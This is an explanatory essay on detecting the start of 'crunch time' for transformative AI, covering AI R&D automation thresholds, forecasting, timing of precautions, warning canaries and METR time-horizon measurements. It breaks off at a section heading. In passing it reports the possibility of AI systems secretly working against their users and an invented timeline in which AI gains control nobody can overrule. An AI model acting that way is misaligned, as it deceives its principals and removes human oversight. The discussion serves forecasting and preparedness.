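# Signs that crunch time for transformative AI is beginning, and how to detect them

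## What is crunch time, and what would count as its start?

Crunch time means a short period in which people must make many high-stakes decisions about AI, and after which it is mostly too late to make them well. Writers who use the term usually place it around the time AI systems take over most AI research, because progress could then speed up greatly. Nobody knows whether such a period will come. If it does, companies, governments and funders may have only months to act, so it matters whether any observable signs would show that it had begun.

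### Transformative AI and the automation of AI research

The decisions concern transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution, or larger. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave the term roughly this sense in 2016. This definition is based on effects, so an AI system could qualify without resembling a human mind. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) found that other writers used the term more loosely, and it proposed three levels. "Narrowly transformative" AI would change a single domain in a way that nobody could in practice reverse, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI would reach most parts of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI would bring change on the scale of the agricultural or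 industrial revolution, which is what Karnofsky meant and what most discussion of crunch time is about.

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems better. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four activities: choosing research ideas, designing experiments (including writing code and gathering data), running them, and analysing the results. AI R&D automation means that AI systems do this work. It ranges from a researcher asking a chatbot for hypotheses to a company where teams of AI agents carry out all four activities.

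*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) counts any use of AI that speeds up AI R&D as automation. By that broad definition, automation began some time ago. The report covers a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. One participant, an employee of a leading AI company, had used internal AI tools to produce about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. Some observers see such work as the start of a feedback loop, while others compare it to the switch from machine code to modern programming languages.

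A start date therefore needs a threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed several in a 2026 essay on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. They are based on imagining that every human worker is removed from a field and estimating how far output would fall. In farming it would still fall by 100%, because the machines would stand idle. A field reaches "adequacy" when output would no longer fall by the full 100%, because machines alone could make some progress, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI systems would do more damage than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output, as it would in chess. Cotra counts AI R&D as fully automated somewhat beyond parity, when the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%, a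 figure she calls arbitrary. She thought AI research was very close to adequacy, with parity perhaps two years further on and supremacy within another year.

Full automation matters because it could lead to an "intelligence explosion". I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would bring one about. In the modern version of the idea, AI systems find improvements that yield better AI systems, which then find further improvements sooner. Chan and colleagues add that automated researchers could work around the clock, much faster than people, and in as many copies as the available computing power allows. But they also note that experiments need computing power, which may run short however quickly the ideas come, and that organisations take time to fit new tools into their work. Automating AI R&D could therefore bring a large speed-up that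 later levels off, which would not count as an explosion unless progress kept getting faster. The workshop participants whom Toner and colleagues heard from disagreed about whether to expect acceleration or a plateau, but broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and warrants preparation now.

### How the term narrowed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom titled the last chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) "Crunch time". According to *Superintelligence 29*, a guide for an online reading group, he argued there that people should prioritize problems with a deadline, such as AI safety, over questions in mathematics and philosophy that can wait for better-equipped successors.

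Later writers used the term for shorter and shorter periods. In 2021, *How do we prepare for final crunch time* kept "crunch time" for the whole of this century and added "final crunch time" for the last stretch of a few months to a few years. *Slowing AI crunch time* uses "crunch time" for the period shortly before developers deploy the critical models. On this account, an extra month might be worth more then than now, though how much more is unclear, because researchers would have more powerful systems to help them and governments would be trying to act.

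*What's going on with crunch time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a more general definition. Crunch time is a period when the most important and influenceable decisions about how transformative AI turns out fall close together in time. The decisions may not cluster this way. The most important ones could lie in the past, people could lose influence gradually, or there could be several separate clusters. On this definition, crunch time starts when the clustered decisions begin to come due, and a given level of AI capability is only evidence that this is happening. The essay's author had seen no work on which concrete signs would show that such a period was beginning.

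### Cotra's twelve months

Cotra described a specific version in an interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded on 20 October 2025 and published in 2026. She was a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) when it was recorded. In her scenario, society learns that AI has fully or almost fully automated R&D at the leading AI company, and perhaps at its rivals too. Progress that people had expected to take ten or even thirty years might then take a year or two, or six months. She thinks the systems might not be very dangerous at that point, but that the default path might lead in about 12 months to a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, that nobody could control.

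The figure is a personal judgement and she uses it loosely. At other points in the conversation she speaks of six months, 18 months or two years. Wiblin, in his own summary, writes "perhaps a year or less". She places several decisions in this period:

- How much AI labour to move from making AI more capable to protecting society from it. The protective work includes alignment research (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), patching security flaws before attackers find them, defence against new pathogens, and tools for better collective decisions.
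- Whether to slow down. Cotra would stretch the transition from one year to ten or twenty, and she prefers a slow advance to a ten-year pause followed by a jump.
- Whether rival companies should coordinate, given that a company which slowed down alone could lose its lead.
- Whether funders should spend very large sums, quickly, on AI labour for protective work. Open Philanthropy's own procedure, in which junior staff pass proposals up through several layers of managers, would not suit a billion-dollar decision of this kind.
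- Whether the leading company should sell access to its best systems or keep them for itself.

Cotra's plan for using the period works only under certain conditions. For at least six months or a year by default, AI systems must be good enough to change safety research and still weak enough to control, and people must notice this stage approaching. The minimum length is a condition of the plan, not a second forecast alongside the 12 months. The systems must also be good at more than AI R&D. Cotra can imagine AI that is very good at making its successors learn faster but useless for everything else, in which case people would know that time was short but have no AI help in using it. She already sees a milder form of this unevenness, in that AI helps her friends in machine-learning research far more than it helps her with grant decisions.

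Some protective measures, such as stockpiling masks and vaccines, take too long to start during the window. The AI systems might also secretly work against the people using them. Cotra thinks a more ordinary failure is most likely. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 excellent researchers might assign only 100 of them to safety, because its competitors are close behind and it never committed to assigning a particular share.

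### Four dates that are easy to confuse

Someone who says "it is starting" could mean any of four events: the first sign, the opening of the window, the point of no return (after which nobody can influence the outcome much), or the arrival of human-level AI. The timeline below is invented and is only meant to distinguish these events.

| Date | Event | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2031 | First sign | Researchers at the leading AI company notice that useful results come about twice as fast as a year earlier |
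| September 2031 | The window opens | AI systems do nearly all of the company's research, and its managers and several governments must decide whether to slow down |
| June 2032 | Point of no return | The company has given AI systems so much control over training and security that nobody can overrule them |
| November 2032 | Human-level AI arrives | An AI system matches the best human experts at every task they can do on a computer |

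The window in this example lasts nine months. Warning time is the time between a sign appearing and the window closing. Anyone inside the company who understands the March finding has 15 months of warning. A minister who first hears of the finding in February 2032 has four months, and one who waits for human-level AI is five months too late.

The order can change. In Cotra's account, AI that outperforms every expert probably comes before AI that nobody can control, which would swap the last two rows. If a company keeps its results private, the first publicly visible sign could also come after the window opens. The first date could be near even if little seems to be happening now. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, compares the situation to water that has warmed from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit. The water isn't bubbling yet, but anyone who knows its boiling point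 can predict that it will boil at 212.

Cotra's own forecasts also separate the stages. In January 2026, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that by the end of the year there was a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI R&D, a 5% chance of AI that beats the leading expert in every domain, and a 0.5% chance of a loss of control that not even the US military could reverse. Her main route to the 5% was automation in the middle of the year followed by a rapid explosion, so she evidently takes seriously a gap of only a few months between those two stages. The drop to 0.5% fits her view that the uncontrollable stage usually takes longer to reach. About a month later, a new model did so well on software tasks that she already thought her forecast of AI's programming ability at the end of the year was much too conservative. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*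 (2026) that she no longer saw any solid trend that ruled out full automation soon, though she still thought it much more likely within three to five years than in 2026.

One candidate for the start of crunch time is Cotra's near-full automation. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) offers another, the "Automated Coder", which is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is in effect Cotra's parity applied only to programming. It leaves out the choice of research ideas, where she thinks AI still lags behind people, so it would probably come sooner and leave more time. But it would be weaker evidence that the time for urgent decisions had come, since a company could automate its programming and still be limited by human judgement about what to try.

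All these markers are hard to observe directly. No company will dismiss its whole technical staff to find out how much progress slows. Cotra points out that nobody would hand research over to AI systems that could only just manage it, so the adequacy threshold may pass unnoticed. Observers will have to infer the start of crunch time from indirect indicators, and may never be very confident. *What's going on with crunch time* contrasts a world in which the probability that crunch time has begun jumps from 5% to 65% with one in which it stays near 48% indefinitely. The concept works well as a signal to change course only in the first world.

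### The whole field or one domain

The scenarios above concern the entire field of AI, because faster AI research would affect every use of the technology. Crunch time can also begin in a single domain. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of existing AI in surveillance, or in autonomous weapons such as drone swarms, could already change policing or warfare irreversibly. For someone drafting rules on such weapons, the decisive months would come when armies choose whether to adopt them, whatever was happening in AI research.

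A window in one domain may not lead to a general one. Steam power began as a single critical technology and helped set off the industrial revolution, whereas nuclear weapons transformed warfare but did not, at least directly, lead to anything broader. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open which pattern AI will follow, and say that radical change could arrive without a smaller transformation first as a warning.

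### Is there a window to detect?

If Cotra is roughly right, looking for signs is well worth the trouble, because there would be time to act on them but the window would be short enough to miss. The signs would appear first inside the AI companies, where research would speed up before the rest of the economy changed. She wants a warning that is early and hard for sceptics to dismiss, but she admits that few indicators are both.

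Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put less trust in any alarm. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that smooth progress can have abrupt results. In a mass of uranium, each neutron sets off reactions that release further neutrons. If the average number of successors is just below one, the reaction dies out. Adding a little more uranium can raise the average just above one, and the reaction then grows exponentially, though the underlying physics has not changed. They suspect that intelligence has similar thresholds, since a human brain is broadly a chimpanzee's brain made three or four times larger.

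The comparison shows that a sudden change is possible, but it is little evidence of how probable one is. Physicists also know which number to watch, which makes detection easier. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody knows the corresponding number for AI, or how close present systems are to it. They call a fast take-off "decently likely" and add that their main argument, that superintelligence would kill everyone, does not depend on it. Their view implies that the absence of signs should reassure nobody, and that people should act before any appear.

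Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to spread slowly through society, with no single critical period. Narayanan gave one reason in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, his dialogue with Cotra in Asterisk. AI systems have to learn to handle unusual cases, often by doing real tasks in real organisations. This takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects while a system still makes mistakes. On this view, even a real and dramatic speed-up inside an AI company would not necessarily mean that society as a whole is changing quickly. An observer should instead watch how fast hospitals, courts and firms hand over real work to AI, one sector at a time.

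Narayanan's speed limit probably applies least to AI research. AI companies are real organisations too, but Toner and colleagues point out that their staff know their models' strengths and develop them with their own research tasks in mind. Cotra's feedback loop could therefore start while most of the economy was still learning to use earlier AI products. The harder disagreement is over whether the resulting systems could have decisive effects before thousands of organisations adopt them. Toner and colleagues doubt that data on automation's progress will be enough to settle such disputes, because people with different views start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

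## Why does a forecast of arrival not say when to act?

People who start from different assumptions about AI research also reach very different forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed these forecasts for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Language models did most of the drafting, and the researchers checked and revised the text. The review concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The dates range widely:

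- Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years.
- The median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site with a fairly low bar for AGI, was about 2033 in early 2026. In 2020 it had been about 2070.
- In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. A year earlier it had been 2060.
- The 2023 survey also asked about the full automation of labour. There the median was 2116.

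The last two medians are 69 years apart, although they come from similar-sounding questions in the same survey. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which event people are forecasting. Sarma and colleagues separate three. First, an AI system with a particular ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, companies put it into widely used products. Later still, it changes productivity, jobs or national security on a large scale. AI researchers usually forecast the first event and economists the last, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major effect on jobs until 2045" could both be correct.

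Experts also disagree when the question is precise. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it a 30% chance.

Even if forecasters agreed on a date, a government would still have to work out when to act. That also depends on how long the action takes and what would be lost by acting too early or too late. In war games held in 2024, players' policy recommendations varied greatly with how much lead time they thought they had and how they defined AGI.

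### Counting back from the deadline

Let T be the date by which an action must be working, t the date someone starts it, and L its lead time, from the decision until it takes effect. The action comes too late if T falls before t + L, which has probability P(T < t + L). Cryptographers use a similar calculation, Mosca's inequality, to decide when to replace codes that quantum computers may one day break.

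T often differs from the date AGI arrives. For a measure against losing control of AI, T is the point of no return. For a retraining programme, T may come years after the first AGI.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance that T falls before the end of 2029, rising evenly to a 50% chance that it falls before the end of 2032.

| Start of the action | Chance that a three-year action is too late | Chance that a six-month action is too late |
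|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 30% | under 30% |
| End of 2027 | 37% | under 30% |
| End of 2028 | 43% | under 30% |
| End of 2029 | 50% | 33% |

An action that takes three years and starts at the end of 2026 will be ready at the end of 2029, so it has a 30% chance of being too late. Starting a year later raises that chance to about 37%, because it adds a third of the 20-point difference between the two forecasts.

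The same rule gives a latest starting date. A government that accepts a 30% risk of being late must start the three-year action by the end of 2026, six years before the median date for T. It can wait until the middle of 2029 to start the six-month action. If the forecasts were for the arrival of AGI, and the action had to work a year before that, a three-year action started at the end of 2026 would have a 37% chance of being too late.

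A government can easily underestimate how much risk it adds by waiting. Suppose 10 of the 30 points fall in 2027, and transformative AI does not arrive that year. At the end of 2027, the government recalculates and finds a 30% chance that a three-year action started then would be too late (about 27 of the remaining 90 points). That is the same risk as a year earlier, but it would now be 22% if the government had started at the end of 2026. A government that compares each year's figure only with the previous year's could put off the decision indefinitely.

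### What early and late action cost

A simple rule from weather forecasting determines when a precaution is worth its cost. Let C be the cost of acting, D the loss that acting would avoid, and p the probability that the danger comes and the action is ready in time. Acting always costs C and saves D with probability p, so it is worthwhile on average if p is greater than C divided by D. For example, if a stockpile of protective equipment costs $1 billion and would avoid $20 billion of damage in a pandemic, it is worth buying if p is above 5%, even though most of the alarms that prompt such purchases might be false.

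This rule covers whether to act at all. Choosing between acting now and acting next year requires comparing the two dates. If the stockpile in the example above takes three years to build, starting at the end of 2026 instead of a year later matters only when T falls in 2030, which has a probability of just under 7%. A year's delay therefore has an expected cost of about $1.3 billion, which is more than it could save, because the whole stockpile costs only $1 billion. A delay might be worthwhile for a law that would do far less harm if its drafters had another year of evidence.

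An earlier forecast can weaken the case for starting a long project. A funder who is sure that T falls before 2029 should drop a three-year project, since it cannot be ready in time, and pay for something faster. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right. They conclude that governments should begin at once and prioritize actions they can carry out quickly.

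### When waiting for a sign works

A decision-maker could also wait for a sign that crunch time is beginning and act then. This works only if the warning time exceeds the lead time by enough to notice the sign and make the decision. In the last section's invented timeline, people inside the AI company had 15 months of warning, which is enough to complete a six-month action but not a three-year one. The minister, who heard of the finding with four months left, could complete neither.

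Cotra gives an example of each kind in her interview with 80,000 Hours. Her slow example is stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines, which needs physical infrastructure. She also doubts that AI would help much with this by the time it had the dangerous abilities the stockpile is meant to guard against. AI systems learn best on tasks where success is quickly apparent, so they may be good at planning a factory well before they can run one.

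Buying AI labour is much faster. At the time of the interview, over 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid people's salaries. Cotra thought that within a few years most of it might instead go to API credits (prepaid access to a company's AI models) or to renting the chips that run them. A funder can buy these after the sign appears, and has good reason to wait, because the systems on sale during crunch time would be far better than today's.

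But the lead time is short only if someone is willing to sell. The leading company might keep its best systems for itself, and many other buyers might want the same chips at the same time. Funders could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on contracts and on who may approve a very large purchase. These preparations cost little compared with the purchase, and they leave less work to do once the sign appears.

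### The value of waiting

Waiting is most attractive when an action is irreversible, meaning that its cost can't be recovered or its effects can't be undone. Suppose an agency can spend $10 million on a centre that would save $30 million if AI progress is fast and nothing if it is slow. If the two cases are equally likely, building now gains the agency $5 million on average (half of 30, minus 10). If the agency can wait a year and learn which case holds, it will build only in the fast case, where it gains $20 million, so its average gain is $10 million. The extra $5 million is the option value, the gain from keeping the choice open.

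Delay can be irreversible too. Suppose that in half of the fast cases a year's wait makes the centre useless, and that the agency finds this out before it spends the money. The average gain from waiting then falls back to $5 million, which is no better than building now. If waiting makes the centre useless in more than half of the fast cases, the agency should build now.

Knowing that a decision is hard to undo is not enough to determine when to make it. A law that restricts AI research may be hard to repeal, and the harm it does may last. Without the law, companies may come to depend on AI systems that they can no longer switch off. Both sides can therefore appeal to irreversibility, and the right choice depends on which loss is larger and more likely.

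It also depends on whether anyone learns anything by waiting. In the example, the agency learns the truth after a year, but Sarma and colleagues expect the disagreement about AGI to last, perhaps until events settle it. Waiting a year has no option value if no new evidence arrives, however serious the mistake would be. Good indicators make waiting more valuable, which is one reason to look for them.

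### Three analyses of timing

Several researchers have asked how people working to reduce AI risk should spread their efforts over time. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, gave the classic argument for delay in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. Existential risks are those that could destroy humanity or its long-term prospects. Ord's main reason is "nearsightedness", the difficulty of seeing a distant danger clearly. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that the real problem lay elsewhere, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

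Ord balances this against four reasons to start early:

- A movement that is heading in the wrong direction loses less if it changes course soon.
- Skills and better organisation pay off for longer if people acquire them early.
- Recruitment and investment can multiply the effort available later. He thought an hour of early movement building might yield a hundred hours of later work.
- Some research has to happen in sequence, so extra people cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this one.

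Ord's argument is qualitative and assumes that most of the risk lies decades away. He cited a survey in which the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. On that basis, he thought research on specific dangers might be worth less than a tenth as much if done immediately rather than later, while work on growth or a change of course might be worth ten times as much. He recommended focusing more on growth and direction for the next decade, and more on specific research after that. That decade ended in 2024, so his reasoning now favours specific research more than it did. According to Wiblin's summary of a 2026 interview, Ord recommends a balanced portfolio and agrees that work aimed at an early arrival has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected.

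*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away. It assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so the chance of solving it grows with the logarithm of the total work done. This means an extra unit of work is worth less when the total is larger. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each unit is worth more.

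His first model assumes that extra work today has no effect on how much other people do. The value of work on early AI, relative to work on late AI, is then the product of three ratios. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at his own institute for estimates and took the medians:

- Early AI is 0.22 times as likely as late AI.
- Work done now is 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, because people can see nearer dangers more clearly.
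- The late problem will receive 10 times as much work in total.

The product is 3.3, so work on early AI is about three times as valuable, even though early AI is much less likely. His second model assumes instead that work attracts more work, and that total effort keeps growing exponentially until AI arrives. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has received so far, not on the future total. The median estimate was that late AI had received three times as much work as early AI, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. On these assumptions, work on late AI is about one and a half times as valuable.

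Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them. The estimates are also sensitive to their inputs. Individual answers for the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, which give results of about 0.5 and 10 in the first model. Even so, the general point holds that a less likely early date can deserve as much attention as a more likely late one.

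*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder with about $4 billion for reducing AI risk, who decides each year how much to spend on research and how much on influence over AI developers. Unspent money grows, at first by 20% a year and later by 8.5%. Each extra dollar spent in a year achieves less than the one before. Research slowly becomes outdated, and influence fades faster and becomes more expensive as competitors arrive. As preparation accumulates, the chance of a good outcome rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The funder chooses the spending schedule that gives the highest chance of a good outcome, averaged over AGI's possible arrival dates.

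In most cases the funder does best by spending between 5% and 35% of its capital each year in the first decade. At the time, real funders were spending at most 3%. With a median arrival date of 2030 and medium difficulty, the best rate is about 30%. It falls to about 12% for a median of 2040 and 10% for 2050.

Cook and Corlouer also tested a "fire alarm", a period before AGI in which the funder knows exactly when it will arrive. An alarm six months ahead, during which the funder spends 10% of the money, raises the modelled chance of success by 36% relative to having no alarm. An alarm a year ahead, with 20% of the money spent, raises it by 56%. In the model, the best rate of spending before the alarm also goes up, although one might expect a funder who counts on an alarm to save more beforehand.

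These gains are probably overestimates, because any real sign would be uncertain and might be false. The model also has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he gave some only five minutes' thought. The estimate of available money drew on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed weeks after publication. The collapse is also an argument against saving, since money held back for crunch time may be gone when it comes. Finally, the model assumes a single funder, but real funders respond to one another, and each may hold back in the hope that others will pay.

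The models of Cook and Corlouer and of Cotton-Barratt assume that spending cannot change the arrival date. This is reasonable for research grants but not for a decision to slow AI down, which is meant to change that date. A slowdown that works gives every other action more time, so these models understate its value.

### Matching policies to events

A government has many decisions to make, with different deadlines. Sarma and colleagues suggest tying each kind of policy to the event that matters for it, but warn against making the response automatic.

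Safety and security policy should follow demonstrated capability. An AI system that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. Governments therefore need access to new systems before release, and staff who can test them. According to the review, these policies should assume the shorter of the plausible forecasts, because being caught unprepared is far worse than building a testing programme too soon. Capability alone does not determine the danger, since practical obstacles may still stop an attacker from using it.

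Labour policy can follow observed economic effects, such as lost jobs, falling wages and changes in productivity, if disruption takes years and leaves time to adjust. If AI automated a wide range of office work quickly, retraining might not help, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time. Even if disruption is slow, unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to legislate and set up. Under the lead-time rule, governments can wait for job losses before they pay out money, but they have to build the system that pays it much earlier.

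Support for research, training and computing infrastructure should depend on neither trigger. These investments build on one another and take years to mature, so stopping and restarting them with each new forecast would be wasteful. This part of the advice reflects RAND's focus on American competitiveness. Someone who thinks faster AI research is itself the danger would make this support depend on the forecasts too.

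Sarma and colleagues also describe the dispute over whether to plan for an early arrival. Supporters of early planning compare two mistakes. If transformative AI comes in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, dangerous systems may be in use without safeguards while governments improvise rules. If it comes in 2050 and governments prepared in the 2020s, they will have paid for experts, testing and monitoring sooner than they needed to, but these are useful anyway.

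One objection is that this comparison leaves out the precautions with the greatest downsides. Money spent on a speculative danger is not available for present ones. Premature regulation can favour large companies over small ones, hinder open-source development and block defensive uses of AI. It can also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. These losses are spread out and slow to appear, so people tend to give them too little weight. And if a possible catastrophe is bad enough, the same reasoning can justify almost any precaution.

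The review favours measures that are useful whenever AI arrives, such as technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems. This is sound advice for inexpensive measures, which pass the cost-loss test even at low probabilities. It does not help much with the decisions that Cotra expects to dominate crunch time, such as whether to slow AI development. A slowdown would be very costly if the danger were not real, but it might come too late if governments waited for proof. That decision depends heavily on how likely it is that the window is opening, and on how long before the deadline anyone can know it.

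## Can capability milestones and benchmarks give the sign?

One way to detect the start of crunch time is to list things that AI cannot yet do and watch for the first success. Researchers also track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems. Both methods measure what AI can do, so they give only indirect evidence that urgent decisions must soon be made.

### Etzioni's canaries

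In February 2020, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published a list of such milestones in MIT Technology Review. He called them canaries, after the birds that coal miners took underground to warn them of poisonous gas. He proposed four:

- AI that formulates its own learning problems. A teenager who wants to drive decides to practise parking, notices what went wrong and uses the instructor's advice. In Etzioni's view, machines did none of this for themselves.
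- Cars that drive themselves as well as people drive. A limited service would not count.
- AI doctors that interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues, as well as reading scans.
- A voice assistant that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

Etzioni left the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, off his list of warning signs because he thought success would mean human-level AI had already arrived. He also left out victories at games such as Go, where people had done most of the work of framing the problem. Once one of his warning signs appeared, he expected "ample time" to design off-switches and agree on limits.

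In *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, agreed that human-level AI would be near once AI could frame learning problems, work as a doctor or hold such a conversation. But he objected to waiting for these signs before preparing, because preparation might take many years. He compared it to funding a disease-control agency only after a local outbreak has begun to spread. Etzioni had assumed that the signs would leave enough time to prepare, but he estimated neither how much warning they would give nor how long preparation would take.

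The conversation canary was the first sign to appear. Etzioni had told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on "because it is too large", and Alexa could not work out what "it" was. A reader of Kokotajlo's reply pointed out that language models were already improving on puzzles of this kind. GPT-2, released in 2019, had raised the best model score from 63% to 71%, against about 92% for people. ChatGPT, which could discuss almost any topic, appeared in November 2022. Four years later, AI still did not match people at everything, so this sign did not come too late. But Etzioni had not said how long after the sign AI would reach that level, so nobody could have used it to predict a date.

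The driving and medical canaries are harder to judge. Waymo has carried paying passengers without a driver since 2020, but only in certain areas, and Etzioni's standard was human-level driving. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu and colleagues at Google found that their system diagnosed more accurately than primary care doctors when both consulted by text with actors playing patients, but this is much less than a doctor's whole job. AI could take over AI research without being able to drive or treat patients, so crunch time might begin before AI reaches either milestone.

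The ability to frame learning problems is the most relevant to AI research, and the evidence on it is mixed. AI agents now carry out many experiments, but choosing what to investigate is harder for them. METR recently asked AI models to design new tests of AI ability. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

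### A method for choosing canaries

Etzioni chose his canaries by intuition. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a more systematic method, which starts from a particular event that people want to be warned about:

1. Experts from several fields describe what still stands in the way. Machine-learning researchers are asked about the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists about human abilities that machines lack. Each limitation then becomes a milestone.
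2. The experts draw a map of how the milestones depend on one another. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B.
3. The canaries are the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck that later milestones cannot bypass.

For example, the event might be AI that manipulates elections effectively. Online political campaigners might explain that voters stop chatting once they notice they are talking to a bot. Language experts would then map the skills a more convincing bot needs, and regulators could watch for the skill that most of the others depend on.

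Cremer and Whittlestone also tried the method on AI that performs like an average adult at economically relevant tasks. They took the milestones from Cremer's earlier interviews with 25 experts but drew the arrows themselves, and they describe the map as far from definitive. They identified three candidate canaries from it. The first was the ability to represent things as separate, abstract parts that can be recombined, which they expected to support grammar and mathematical reasoning. The second was flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise what it knew. The third was the ability to reason about things not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

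These canaries have not worked well as alarms. Language models now write grammatically, and AI has proved open conjectures in mathematics, so some of the abilities that were supposed to follow the first canary have arrived. But nobody had agreed on a test for the canary itself, so it is unclear whether neural networks acquired it unnoticed or the later abilities never depended on it and the map was wrong. Flexible memory has a similar problem, because its definition does not settle whether it is enough for an AI agent to write notes to itself and consult them later.

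Cremer and Whittlestone foresaw some of these difficulties, warning that maps of such a broad event would be unreliable and that one breakthrough might lead to the next too quickly for anyone to respond. They also favoured a low bar for calling something a canary, because they thought some wasted monitoring was better than a missed warning. The method probably suits narrow events better, since experts can define and test their milestones more precisely.

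### How METR measures a time horizon

A continuous measurement avoids having to pick the right milestone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known one, METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI system's time horizon. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, or an expert's estimate where reliable timings are missing. Each AI system then attempts every task six times, with access to tools. METR fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to task length,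 and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve gives the chance of success as P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α), where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and α determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and α is 1, the system has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, so its "80% horizon" is half an hour. Its chance is 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

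A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster. The AI's success rate of about 50% is an average across such tasks, and its chance of success varies from one to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest, so a single success is weak evidence of a dependable skill. The human timings come from contractors new to the project. On tasks taken from METR's code, METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than these contractors.

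The record so far is as follows:

| METR's result | AI system | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best model at the time | About 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new and harder tasks | Up to 27 hours |

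The last result comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth per year. Earlier in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* found the same rate, compared with about threefold per year before 2024. The change of tasks makes it harder to test statistically whether the pace really changed.

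A single result can easily mislead. The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 led Cotra to call her January forecast too conservative. She explained on Planned Obsolescence that her median for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 had been 24 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to that median, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

It is also unclear what horizon length would signal crunch time. Some people watch for a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from 27 hours to a month in a little over nine months. The AI Futures Project has considered 80% horizons of between about 3 and 125 years. At the same pace, horizons would grow from the bottom of that range to the top in about 19 months. The date therefore depends less on the exact threshold than on whether the trend continues and whether tasks of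 this kind are what holds AI research back.

### Saturation and contamination

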